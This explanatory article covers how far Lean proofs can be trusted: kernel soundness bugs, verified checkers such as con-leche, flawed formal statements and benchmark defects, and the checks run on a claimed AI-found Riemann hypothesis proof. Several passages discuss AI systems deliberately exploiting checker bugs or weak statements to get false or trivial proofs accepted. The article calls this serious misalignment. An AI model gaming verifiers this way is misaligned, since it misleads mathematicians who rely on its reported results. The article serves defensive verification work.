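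Independent checkers cannot recheck Hellwig's proof in its present form, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Since Lean 4.29, `native_decide` has added a separate axiom for each calculation instead of using one general axiom. This lets a reader see which results came from compiled code, and an independent checker can check the rest of the proof by assuming those results.

A project can also look more thoroughly checked than it is. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, Ramos and Soria (2026) proved 2,627 theorems about tournament play in the Pokémon card game without using `sorry` or adding axioms of their own. They state openly that their main results rely on `native_decide`, but searching the source files for `sorry` would not have revealed that reliance.

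### A false disproof that passed two checkers

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. An approximately week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey, also accepted it.

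The disproof was wrong. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, the proposition that can never be true. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` can accept any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report. In their release note, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, they warned that comparator was also vulnerable to the bug.

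In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained that the two checkers had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel left out a check in its handling of a complicated kind of data definition. Nanoda made that check but left out a different one. The project had fixed this omission a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The false proof exploited both omissions. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

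De Moura concluded that independent checkers still work, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each program, but that users must keep both programs up to date. The current version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

Checking a proof with two separately written programs protects less against someone trying to get a false proof accepted than against honest mistakes. An honest mistake would pass only if it happened to trigger a bug in each checker, which is very unlikely. Someone acting deliberately can search for a single false proof that passes both.

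Ordinary proofs could not trigger the kernel bug because the elaborator does the check that the kernel omitted. Some users therefore suggested restricting the features that let code bypass the elaborator. De Moura rejected this because soundness would then depend on the elaborator, which Lean's design treats as untrusted. Someone determined to submit a false proof could also bypass the elaborator in other ways, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself.

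We don't know how likely AI agents are to exploit such bugs on their own initiative. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this without explicit instructions. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet on whether an AI will pass off a false proof through a flaw in Lean. The bettors disagree about the odds, but both think an AI doing this would be a sign of serious misalignment.

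### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, a long-standing developer of the Isabelle proof assistant, drew a less favourable lesson from the disproof in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published on 30 July. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't start.

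Two days later, de Moura reported contrary evidence. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and had found several more bugs. Nanoda caught all of them, and Lean's developers fixed them. On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem on the wider search for soundness bugs in the kernel. Breitner recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. He attributes it to AI models having become very good at finding bugs.

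Selsam's search shows that an independent checker can catch what the kernel misses. It only partly answers Paulson, because Selsam was looking for bugs, and nobody had discovered a false theorem in use by running nanoda on it. But the lack of such a case is weak evidence against independent checkers. Breitner notes that people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean before 2026, so the checkers had little to catch.

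Paulson's second argument is for a small kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining recursive data, such as lists and trees, and the July bug was in the code for these rules. HOL Light and Isabelle instead construct such data from a few simple principles. The construction is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

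Lean's developers seem to accept part of this criticism. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes work on a simpler kernel whose specification would be easier to validate. But a simpler kernel can still contain programming mistakes, which a proof that the checker is correct can rule out.

### Verified checkers

Mario Carneiro had been working on such a proof for years. His checker, lean4lean, can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Lean4Lean* (2024) argues that mistakes in theory and implementation are normal, so developers need a process to prevent or correct them. Lean4lean also had the July bug, because Carneiro had modelled the affected part on the official kernel. The proof of lean4lean's correctness did not yet cover the kind of definition behind the bug, and De Moura thinks that finishing the proof would have exposed it.

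Breitner did not want to wait, so he closely supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof of the checker's consistency. Lean has included con-leche since version 4.35, released in October 2026, and people used it in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

| Checker | Written in | In late July 2026 | Proof of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Accepted the false disproof | None |
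| nanoda | Rust | An outdated version accepted it | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | Had the same bug as the official kernel | In progress |
| con-leche | Lean | Did not exist | Complete, under stated assumptions |
| con-ron | Rust | Did not exist | Shows that it follows con-leche's algorithm |

The consistency proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that the accepted statements can be read as statements about sets in a way that makes them all true. No such reading makes `False` true, so con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of it. The verified checker checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

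The proof covers con-leche's source code but not the compiler that turns it into a working program or the runtime (the supporting code that programs use while running). *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) demonstrates a runtime bug that made Lean display its blue check marks beside a bogus proof.

To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to share a bug. Because the programs share a design, they offer little protection against an error in the algorithm, but the consistency proof already covers that.

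### Whether the verification is circular

Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, even though people wanted a verified checker partly because they doubted that kernel. This apparent circularity is a small problem for honest mistakes, because an error in the proof would go undetected only if it also triggered a bug in the kernel. Only code that bypasses the elaborator could trigger the kernel bugs in de Moura's August 1 postmortem, so the kernel would almost certainly have rejected a proof with an ordinary error.

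Deliberate deception is harder to dismiss. An AI wrote the consistency proof, and an AI that knew of an unreported kernel bug could in principle exploit that bug to certify a faulty checker. Checking the proof with nanoda as well would make this harder, because a false proof would then have to exploit a bug in each program.

Even if every program were perfect, the proof that con-leche is consistent would still have to assume that the set theory behind its model is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. And if Lean's logic contained a contradiction, Lean could prove anything, including con-leche's consistency.

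Hales discussed this foundation in his October 2026 assessment of Lean's reliability for mathematicians. Early set theory allowed the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is contradictory because that set would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. Zermelo's axioms prevent this by restricting which sets exist. Lean uses type theory, where defining such a set is a grammatical error. Hales finds "some reassurance" in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate set theory into a type theory close to Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The translation back needs extra axioms asserting that certain extremely large infinite sets exist.

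Werner and Carneiro's work implies that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory with infinitely many of these large sets is consistent. But two systems can be related in this way and still prove different theorems. For example, if standard set theory is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "set theory is inconsistent", but the new system proves that false statement.

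*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean's logic and the extended set theory can prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so a valid Lean proof of it would also establish it for a mathematician who accepts that set theory.

### The cost of checking again

Even with several verified checkers, a reader relies on more than the kernels. The Lean Language Reference lists comparator's own code, its sandbox and the trusted statement among the remaining assumptions. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide by nanoda's author, adds the operating system and the hardware. Running the check on another machine can expose a hardware fault, but rechecking a very large proof takes a lot of computation.

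Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, describes his attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

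Some projects are already much larger. De Moura mentions one with more than 50 million lines and reports that the current way of running independent checkers does not scale to that size. Lean's developers are working on a more compact format for exporting proofs and on incremental checking, so that an independent checker would not have to start over after a small change.

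## Whether the formal statement says what was claimed

A proof can pass every kernel and still prove the wrong theorem, because no kernel can tell what the author meant. In the Xena post, Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. A Lean version might look like this:

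```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers, which includes 0. Lean compiles the definition without an error, but the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. Other mistakes make a statement easier to prove, so people are less likely to notice them once a proof succeeds.

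### Too strong, too weak and vacuous

The following versions of the theorem differ only in what they require of *a*, *b* and *c*.

| Condition | What the statement amounts to | Can it have a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A false claim, because of 0 | No |
| All three are at least 1 | Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes, a very hard one |
| All three are at least 1, and *c* ≤ *a* | A true but trivial claim | Yes, in a few lines |
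| *a* < 0 | A claim about nothing, since no natural number is below 0 | Yes, in a line or two |

The version without a condition is too strong, since it covers cases that Fermat's theorem leaves out. A statement can also be too strong and still be true. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) discuss a textbook exercise about finite-dimensional vector spaces. The Lean version of the exercise leaves out "finite-dimensional". They call the condition essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts. A proof of the Lean version would therefore also prove the exercise, so the omission is harmless.

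The third version is too weak. An author who wants to list the numbers in order of size could easily write *c* ≤ *a* instead of *a* ≤ *c*. Then *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* is larger than *a*^*n*, which is at least *c*^*n*, so the sum can never equal *c*^*n*. The proof is valid but covers only cases that nobody doubted.

A proof of the last version is a vacuous pass. No natural number is below 0, so the condition never holds, and Lean would also accept the opposite conclusion. Impossible conditions can be hard to spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem described a sequence that repeats every *N* letters and has no shorter period, and the Lean version required that no number below *N* be a period. But 0 counted as a period of every sequence, because shifting a sequence by 0 letters doesn't change it. No sequence could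 meet the requirement, so the theorem had a trivial proof.

Trying to prove formal statements is a good way to catch false ones but a poor way to catch ones that are too weak, because these are easier to prove than the correct statements. Suppose 5 of 100 formal statements of open problems are too weak, and an AI system proves all five but only 10% of the other 95. It will produce 14.5 proofs on average, and about a third of them will be of the wrong statement, although only 5% of the statements were wrong.

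This has happened with problem 124 on a well-known list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved the Lean version, which was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is therefore a reason to reread the formal statement.

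A formal statement that is too strong can also mislead if the AI system is allowed to disprove it. The system could correctly disprove a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that permits 0, then wrongly report a counterexample to the theorem itself.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Some statements, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are too long to read at a glance. Groups are the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem places every finite simple group either in one of several infinite families or among 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Axiom, the company behind AxiomProver, recently announced a formal proof of the theorem.

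The file with the theorem's statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. These lines are in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. According to its description on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the project doesn't aim to curate mathematics the way Mathlib's human authors do. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

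A smaller classification shows the limits of this argument. The theorem "every prime number below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7" is true. If somebody types 8 instead of 7, the theorem becomes false and cannot be proved. But if somebody adds 9 to the list, the theorem is still true, even though 9 is not prime. And if the list includes "any number", the theorem is trivial.

Buzzard's argument is therefore strong for the error that seems most likely, a slip in the long definition of a sporadic group, because the real group would then be missing from the list and would be a counterexample to the formal statement. The argument is weaker if a definition on the list covers too many groups, or if the definition of "simple" covers too few, because either error makes the theorem easier to prove.

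A second theorem, that every group on the list is finite and simple, would catch many of these errors. Together the two theorems would show that the definition of "finite simple group" and the list cover exactly the same groups. An error in one could then go undetected only if the other had a matching error.

An unproved conjecture has no such support. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. Someone has to check those definitions another way before a proof or disproof of the statement would mean much.

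### Lean code for a different theorem

A formal statement can be free of errors and still differ from the paper's claim. Buzzard counts 290 results in OpenAI's October release that come with Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all.

OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Some of these files prove intermediate results, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the collection before all the formalizations were complete. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a substantial result but not the conjecture.

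Lean has not checked the 38 main theorems, though they may still be correct. Lean code for the right theorem does make a difference. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no such code.

Sometimes the Lean theorem covers the most important claim but not the others. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, which have the same topology as the ordinary sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof shows that one such sphere exists. That is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that there are none. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but that claim depends on the written argument.

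### Defects in Lean benchmarks

Developers use collections of formal statements to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. A system gets a point if Lean accepts its proof, so the results look more reliable than those of most AI tests. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 13 published versions of five widely used collections, with about 10,000 problems in all. Their programs reported 4,833 possible defects. For 398 of these, they also produced a certificate, such as a counterexample to the statement or a proof that its conditions contradict each other.

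These figures don't give an error rate. Several versions contain the same problems, so one defect may appear more than once. Just over half of the certified defects, 208, are in one collection, ProverBench, where the programs found 199 unsound axioms. If a problem file states an unproved assumption as an axiom, a system may be able to "solve" the problem by citing that axiom.

Most of the uncertified findings are warnings about arithmetic. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean's library gives default values to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined:

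| Expression | Value in Lean |
|---|---|
| 2/0 | 0 |
| 2 − 3, in the natural numbers | 0 |
| √−1, in the real numbers | 0 |

In ordinary arithmetic, (*n* − 1) + 1 = *n*, but in Lean's natural numbers this fails for *n* = 0, because 0 − 1 is 0 and adding 1 gives 1. The programs flagged 1,518 possible divisions by zero and 796 subtractions that might go below zero. Many of these are probably harmless, because the problem excludes the bad values in a way the programs could not detect.

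The defects can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified defects and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the original versions, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. They also compared another collection, ProofNet, with a version in which people had repaired statements that were too weak, and the provers did worse on the repaired version. In a collection with both kinds of defect, these effects could offset each other and produce a plausible average score.

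Language models were not reliable enough to settle which statements were wrong. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It did especially badly on mistranslated conditions and conclusions, where the reviewer has to understand the mathematics. Newer models may do better, but a model with these results can only suggest which statements a person should read first.

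### The Navier-Stokes translation dispute

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI proved that a smooth solution can break down in finite time. The release included a paper and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two proofs differ in places, and argued that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the written one is correct.

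In their simplest example, Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result, so the theorem was true even though the written proof was wrong.

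One of their two examples from OpenAI's paper is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. The lemma solves an equation whose input is a smooth function *F*, and the estimate limits how quickly the solution can vary. To control the solution's first *m* derivatives, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5.

The difference comes from a sum over waves of different frequencies. With *m* + 4 derivatives, the term for frequency *k* shrinks roughly like 1/|*k*|³, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof makes the terms shrink like 1/|*k*|⁴, which requires one more derivative, so its estimate is weaker. In the second example, an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean proof uses a different method and gets a bound that is hard to compare with the paper's.

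These differences don't cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked. Both are in intermediate steps, and the Lean proof reaches its conclusion using its own versions of those steps. The function in Lemma 8.6 has derivatives of every order, so requiring one more derivative causes no problem. Bastounis and colleagues agree, writing that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

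Their warning matters to people who use the paper for anything besides its main result. A mathematician who cites the estimate with *m* + 4 derivatives relies on something the Lean theorem does not establish. Someone who reads the paper to learn why solutions break down also relies on the written argument, which still needs referees. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) suggests this may become common, because researchers now use Lean proofs as time stamps to claim a theorem before writing it up properly.

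### Whether faithful translation is possible in general

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of AI translation. It involves a textbook-style passage whose author chooses an equation from a numbered list of polynomial equations and defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and notes that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is easy, but the passage makes sense only if *N* exists.

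Finding out whether *N* exists can be extremely hard. For any computer program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program stops on input *n*. For that equation, *N* exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

Even a device that could always tell whether a program stops, which Turing proved no program can do, would not be enough here. We could use it to test inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until we found one on which the program runs forever, but if there were no such input, we would never finish. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method using the device would always work either, and that more complicated passages remain undecidable even with more powerful devices. Therefore, no AI system can always either translate a passage faithfully or correctly report that it has no faithful translation.

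An AI system that keeps trying until Lean accepts something will get some of these passages wrong. For example, the equation *x* + *y* − *n* = 0 has a solution for every *n* (*x* = *n*, *y* = 0), so *N* does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The translation then has *N* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts a proof of the remark even though the author's definition gives *N* no value.

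The theorem rules out a translator that handles every possible text, but a particular translation can still be correct, and people can often verify that it is. Similarly, no program can identify every equivalent mutant, but testers find many of them by hand. A translator can also return "unknown", or state the assumption explicitly, as in "if *N* is the smallest such number, then ...". The textbook author took the existence of *N* for granted, and this version doesn't assert it, but a reader can see that it is missing.

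The practical evidence is more worrying than the theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. One looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and could not find one without a fatal error. These were forum comments on parts of the project, so they don't give an error rate for the whole library. But they show that thousands of accepted declarations can look like much more progress than they are.

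### Finding vacuous passes in hardware

Hardware engineers faced a similar problem decades ago with model checkers, which are programs that test whether a chip design satisfies a rule in every situation the design can reach. One rule might be "whenever a request arrives, an answer follows within three steps". If a fault in the design prevents requests from ever arriving, the rule still holds and the model checker reports a pass.

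According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that controls AI agents, Beer and colleagues identified passes of this kind in 2001, where the condition never occurs and so the interesting part of the rule is never used. They also published an efficient way to detect them. Kupferman and Vardi later defined vacuous passes more generally, as those in which some part of the rule has no effect on the result. Vacuity detection is now standard in commercial model checkers, but *Bounded Loops* points out that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks that agents usually have to pass.

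The method resembles mutation testing, but it changes the rule instead of the program. In the rule "if a request arrives, an answer follows within three steps," an engineer can replace the part about the answer with something impossible. If the altered rule still passes, no request ever arrives.

Not every vacuous pass is a mistake. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuity warnings very informative and others meaningless. For example, a rule about what happens after a power failure will pass vacuously in a model that deliberately omits power failures.

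The same test works for theorems. A mathematician can replace the conclusion with `False` and try to prove the new statement. A proof would show that the conditions contradict each other, as in the CombiBench problem. Failure to find a proof is only weak evidence that the conditions are consistent, because a proof may still exist. An example that meets all the conditions proves that they are consistent, so the theorem is not vacuous, though it could still be too weak.

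### Removing one clause at a time

A statement that isn't vacuous may still contain the wrong conditions. A reader can test each condition by removing it and working out what the statement would then mean. The Riemann hypothesis is a good example because its statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, is short. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes complex numbers as input. The statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

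The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis at first lacked the clause "*s* ≠ 1". The zeta function has no value at 1, because it grows without limit as *s* approaches 1, but in Lean it must have one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean*, recall that when Loeffler announced the formal statement, Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the value at 1 happened to be 0, then 1 would be a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to the original hypothesis.

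That value was an unplanned result of the term 1/(1 − *s*) in the definition. At *s* = 1 the term becomes 1/0, which Lean defines as 0. Loeffler and Stoll calculated that ζ(1) in Lean is therefore (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The original statement had therefore been correct by luck.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes clauses from this statement and from others that came with the November proof, and uses Lean to prove what each change does. Some of those statements concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function, and cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1.

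| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove the clause about −2, −4, −6 and so on | The statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 |
| Remove "*s* ≠ 1" | The statement is equivalent to the original |
| For L-functions, allow a real part of 0 | The statement is false |

The L-function (1 − 2^(−*s*))ζ(*s*) shows why the last change matters. It is zero whenever 2^(−*s*) = 1, which happens at *s* = 0 and at evenly spaced points above and below it, all with real part 0. Changing a single "<" to "≤" would include these zeros and make the statement false.

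The clause "*s* ≠ 1" turned out to be unnecessary, but it saves a reader from having to know what value Lean gives to ζ(1).

Removing clauses tests the conditions but not the definitions behind them. If Mathlib had defined the wrong function and called it `riemannZeta`, every clause could still look right. People can test a definition by proving that the defined object has properties the intended one must have. Mathlib contains proofs that its function equals π²/6 at 2, and that it equals Euler's product over the primes where that product converges.

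The value at 2 is a weak test, because infinitely many functions share that value. Agreement with Euler's product formula is a much stronger test. Away from 1, only one function both matches the formula wherever the product converges and is differentiable everywhere else. Proving both properties therefore shows that the definition is correct everywhere except possibly at 1.

### Matching a proof to a trusted statement

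Once people have agreed on a statement, they need to check that a submitted proof proves it. Comparing the text is not enough, because the submission can redefine the terms. Suppose the statement is the twin prime conjecture, "there are infinitely many numbers *p* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime". If the submission defines "prime" as "greater than 1", its statement can match word for word and be trivial to prove.

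Comparator, the checking tool that Lean's documentation recommends for proofs nobody has reviewed, prevents this. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the person who sets the problem writes a "challenge" file containing the theorem without a proof, and the solver submits a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator checks that the two theorems match and that every definition used in the statement is identical in both files, so it would reject a solution that used the false definition of "prime".

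The tool depends on the challenge file and everything it imports being trustworthy. Compiling the solution before running comparator is also unsafe, because hostile code could replace the theorem in the challenge file with an easier one.

Comparator can't fully check solutions to problems that ask the solver to supply a definition. Its documentation describes a hypothetical challenge in which the solver must fill in a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the answer. A solver could fill in the blank with "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so someone has to verify that the definition actually answers the question.

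Faster tools offer less protection. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes an online service that also compares a proof with a separate statement file. It rejects unfinished proofs, unapproved axioms and altered theorems. In the paper's tests, a typical check took about a hundredth of the time that comparator needed. The service saves time partly by not rechecking stored proofs with the kernel, so it can't catch code that installs a theorem without a kernel check. This limitation may be acceptable when an AI system needs feedback on thousands of attempts, but a slower check is better for the final result.

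A trusted statement file is most useful when someone other than the solver writes it before there is a proof. Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a test for AI provers, supplies a fixed statement of each problem and gives a system credit only if comparator accepts its solution, so the solver can't weaken the theorem to suit the proof it has found.

The format can also make finished work easier to inspect. *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (2026) comes with a Lean proof and a second copy of its main statements that relies only on Mathlib, so a reader can judge those statements without opening the rest of the project. In November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reported using comparator to match that proof to Mathlib's own statement.

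### What a person still has to read

None of these tools can decide whether the challenge file expresses the claim in the paper. Somebody who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the file. Buzzard says this is usually easy for such a person, but the amount of reading varies enormously with the number of definitions the statement needs beyond those in Mathlib. The length of the proof hardly affects it.

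| Statement | Definitions to read beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | None |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture, in the proposed version | More than 10,000 lines |

The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes a few minutes to read because it relies on definitions that specialists have already examined and used in other theorems. An error in a shared definition can still go unnoticed, but each new theorem that uses the definition gives people another chance to find it.

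For the classification, few people could read all 5,600 lines and recognize every mistake. A reviewer could instead ask for proofs of facts that group theorists already know, such as the number of elements in each sporadic group. A group theorist could compare those 26 numbers with published tables in an afternoon. Matching numbers would not prove that the definitions are right, because different groups can have the same number of elements, but a mismatch would show which definition to check.

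## How the Riemann hypothesis proof was checked

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and published it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is that the zeta function is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is 1/2. It implies that the number of primes up to *n* differs from a standard estimate by an amount not much larger than √*n*.

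The release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code and found no comments. Alpöge first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

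People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and nearly all of them are wrong. If one such claim in 1,000 is right, a check with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises the probability only to about 2%, and reaching 99% takes a ratio of about 99,000. Alpöge's claim deserved better starting odds than most, because he is an established number theorist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI had already proved that the zeros in question lie within 3/8 of the line. Even so, the checks had to be very good to settle the matter.

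### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November, eight days before the release, Buzzard posted four questions on the Xena blog for anyone judging a Lean proof, especially one written by AI.

| Question | Main test | An error that would have made it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | People read the statement and its definitions | A missing condition |
| Does the code compile? | Lean builds every file | A proof step that Lean cannot complete |
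| Does the code prove that statement? | A program compares the proved theorem with a separate copy of the statement | A different function under the name `riemannZeta` |
| Does the proof rely on a kernel bug? | Several separately written checkers read the proof | A false step that only a faulty kernel accepts |

The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement on 21 November and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

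Buzzard fixed the questions in advance, so nobody could drop one that the proof failed or keep trying new tests until it passed some. The last entry in Alpöge's timeline is from 16 November, so the questions are older than the finished proof. Alpöge could have prepared for them, but that would have done no harm, because preparing means writing a correct proof of the right statement. The questions leave some room for judgement because they don't specify how many checkers must agree.

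### The build and the statement

Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted most of the early results online within hours, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 Lean files compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release.

Sutherland then listed the axioms that the five main theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones. A `sorry` or an added axiom would have appeared as a fourth entry. Rubinstein, who ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo, also searched the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

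The proof could also have used an altered copy of Mathlib. The theorem uses Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, including the "*s* ≠ 1" clause, but the meaning of that statement depends on how the zeta function is defined. Sutherland therefore compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files, and 378 from other libraries that the proof needs, with the official copies. They matched byte for byte.

For the third question, volunteers wrote a file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and a comparison mode of the verified checker con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same as the one in the file. If the archive had redefined a term, the build could still have succeeded, but this comparison would have failed.

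Readers can also test the result without relying on a definition of the zeta function. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality: for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than e^γ *n* log log *n*, where γ is about 0.577. At 5,040 itself, the divisors add up to 19,344, slightly more than the limit of about 19,237. Volunteers derived the inequality by combining Alpöge's proof with an existing Lean formalization, and Maier reports that the combined proof passed a full comparator run. Someone who doubts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read this statement instead, which needs only divisors, logarithms and one constant.

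The evidence is slightly weaker for the rest of the release. Three of the five theorems concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study the primes in a sequence such as 1, 5, 9, 13, as the zeta function is used to study all primes. Alpöge wrote the statements of these three theorems, as Artificial Wasteland notes, so they had not been through years of use in Mathlib. The joint statement covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much larger families of functions, which none of the five theorems includes.

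### Checkers that accepted and checkers that declined

Sutherland had the following results by 22:05 UTC on the first day. Some checkers read Lean's compiled files, and others read an export, which is a single file containing the whole proof.

| Checker | Input | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 | – |
| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187, five of them on a second attempt | – |
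| nanoda | Export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
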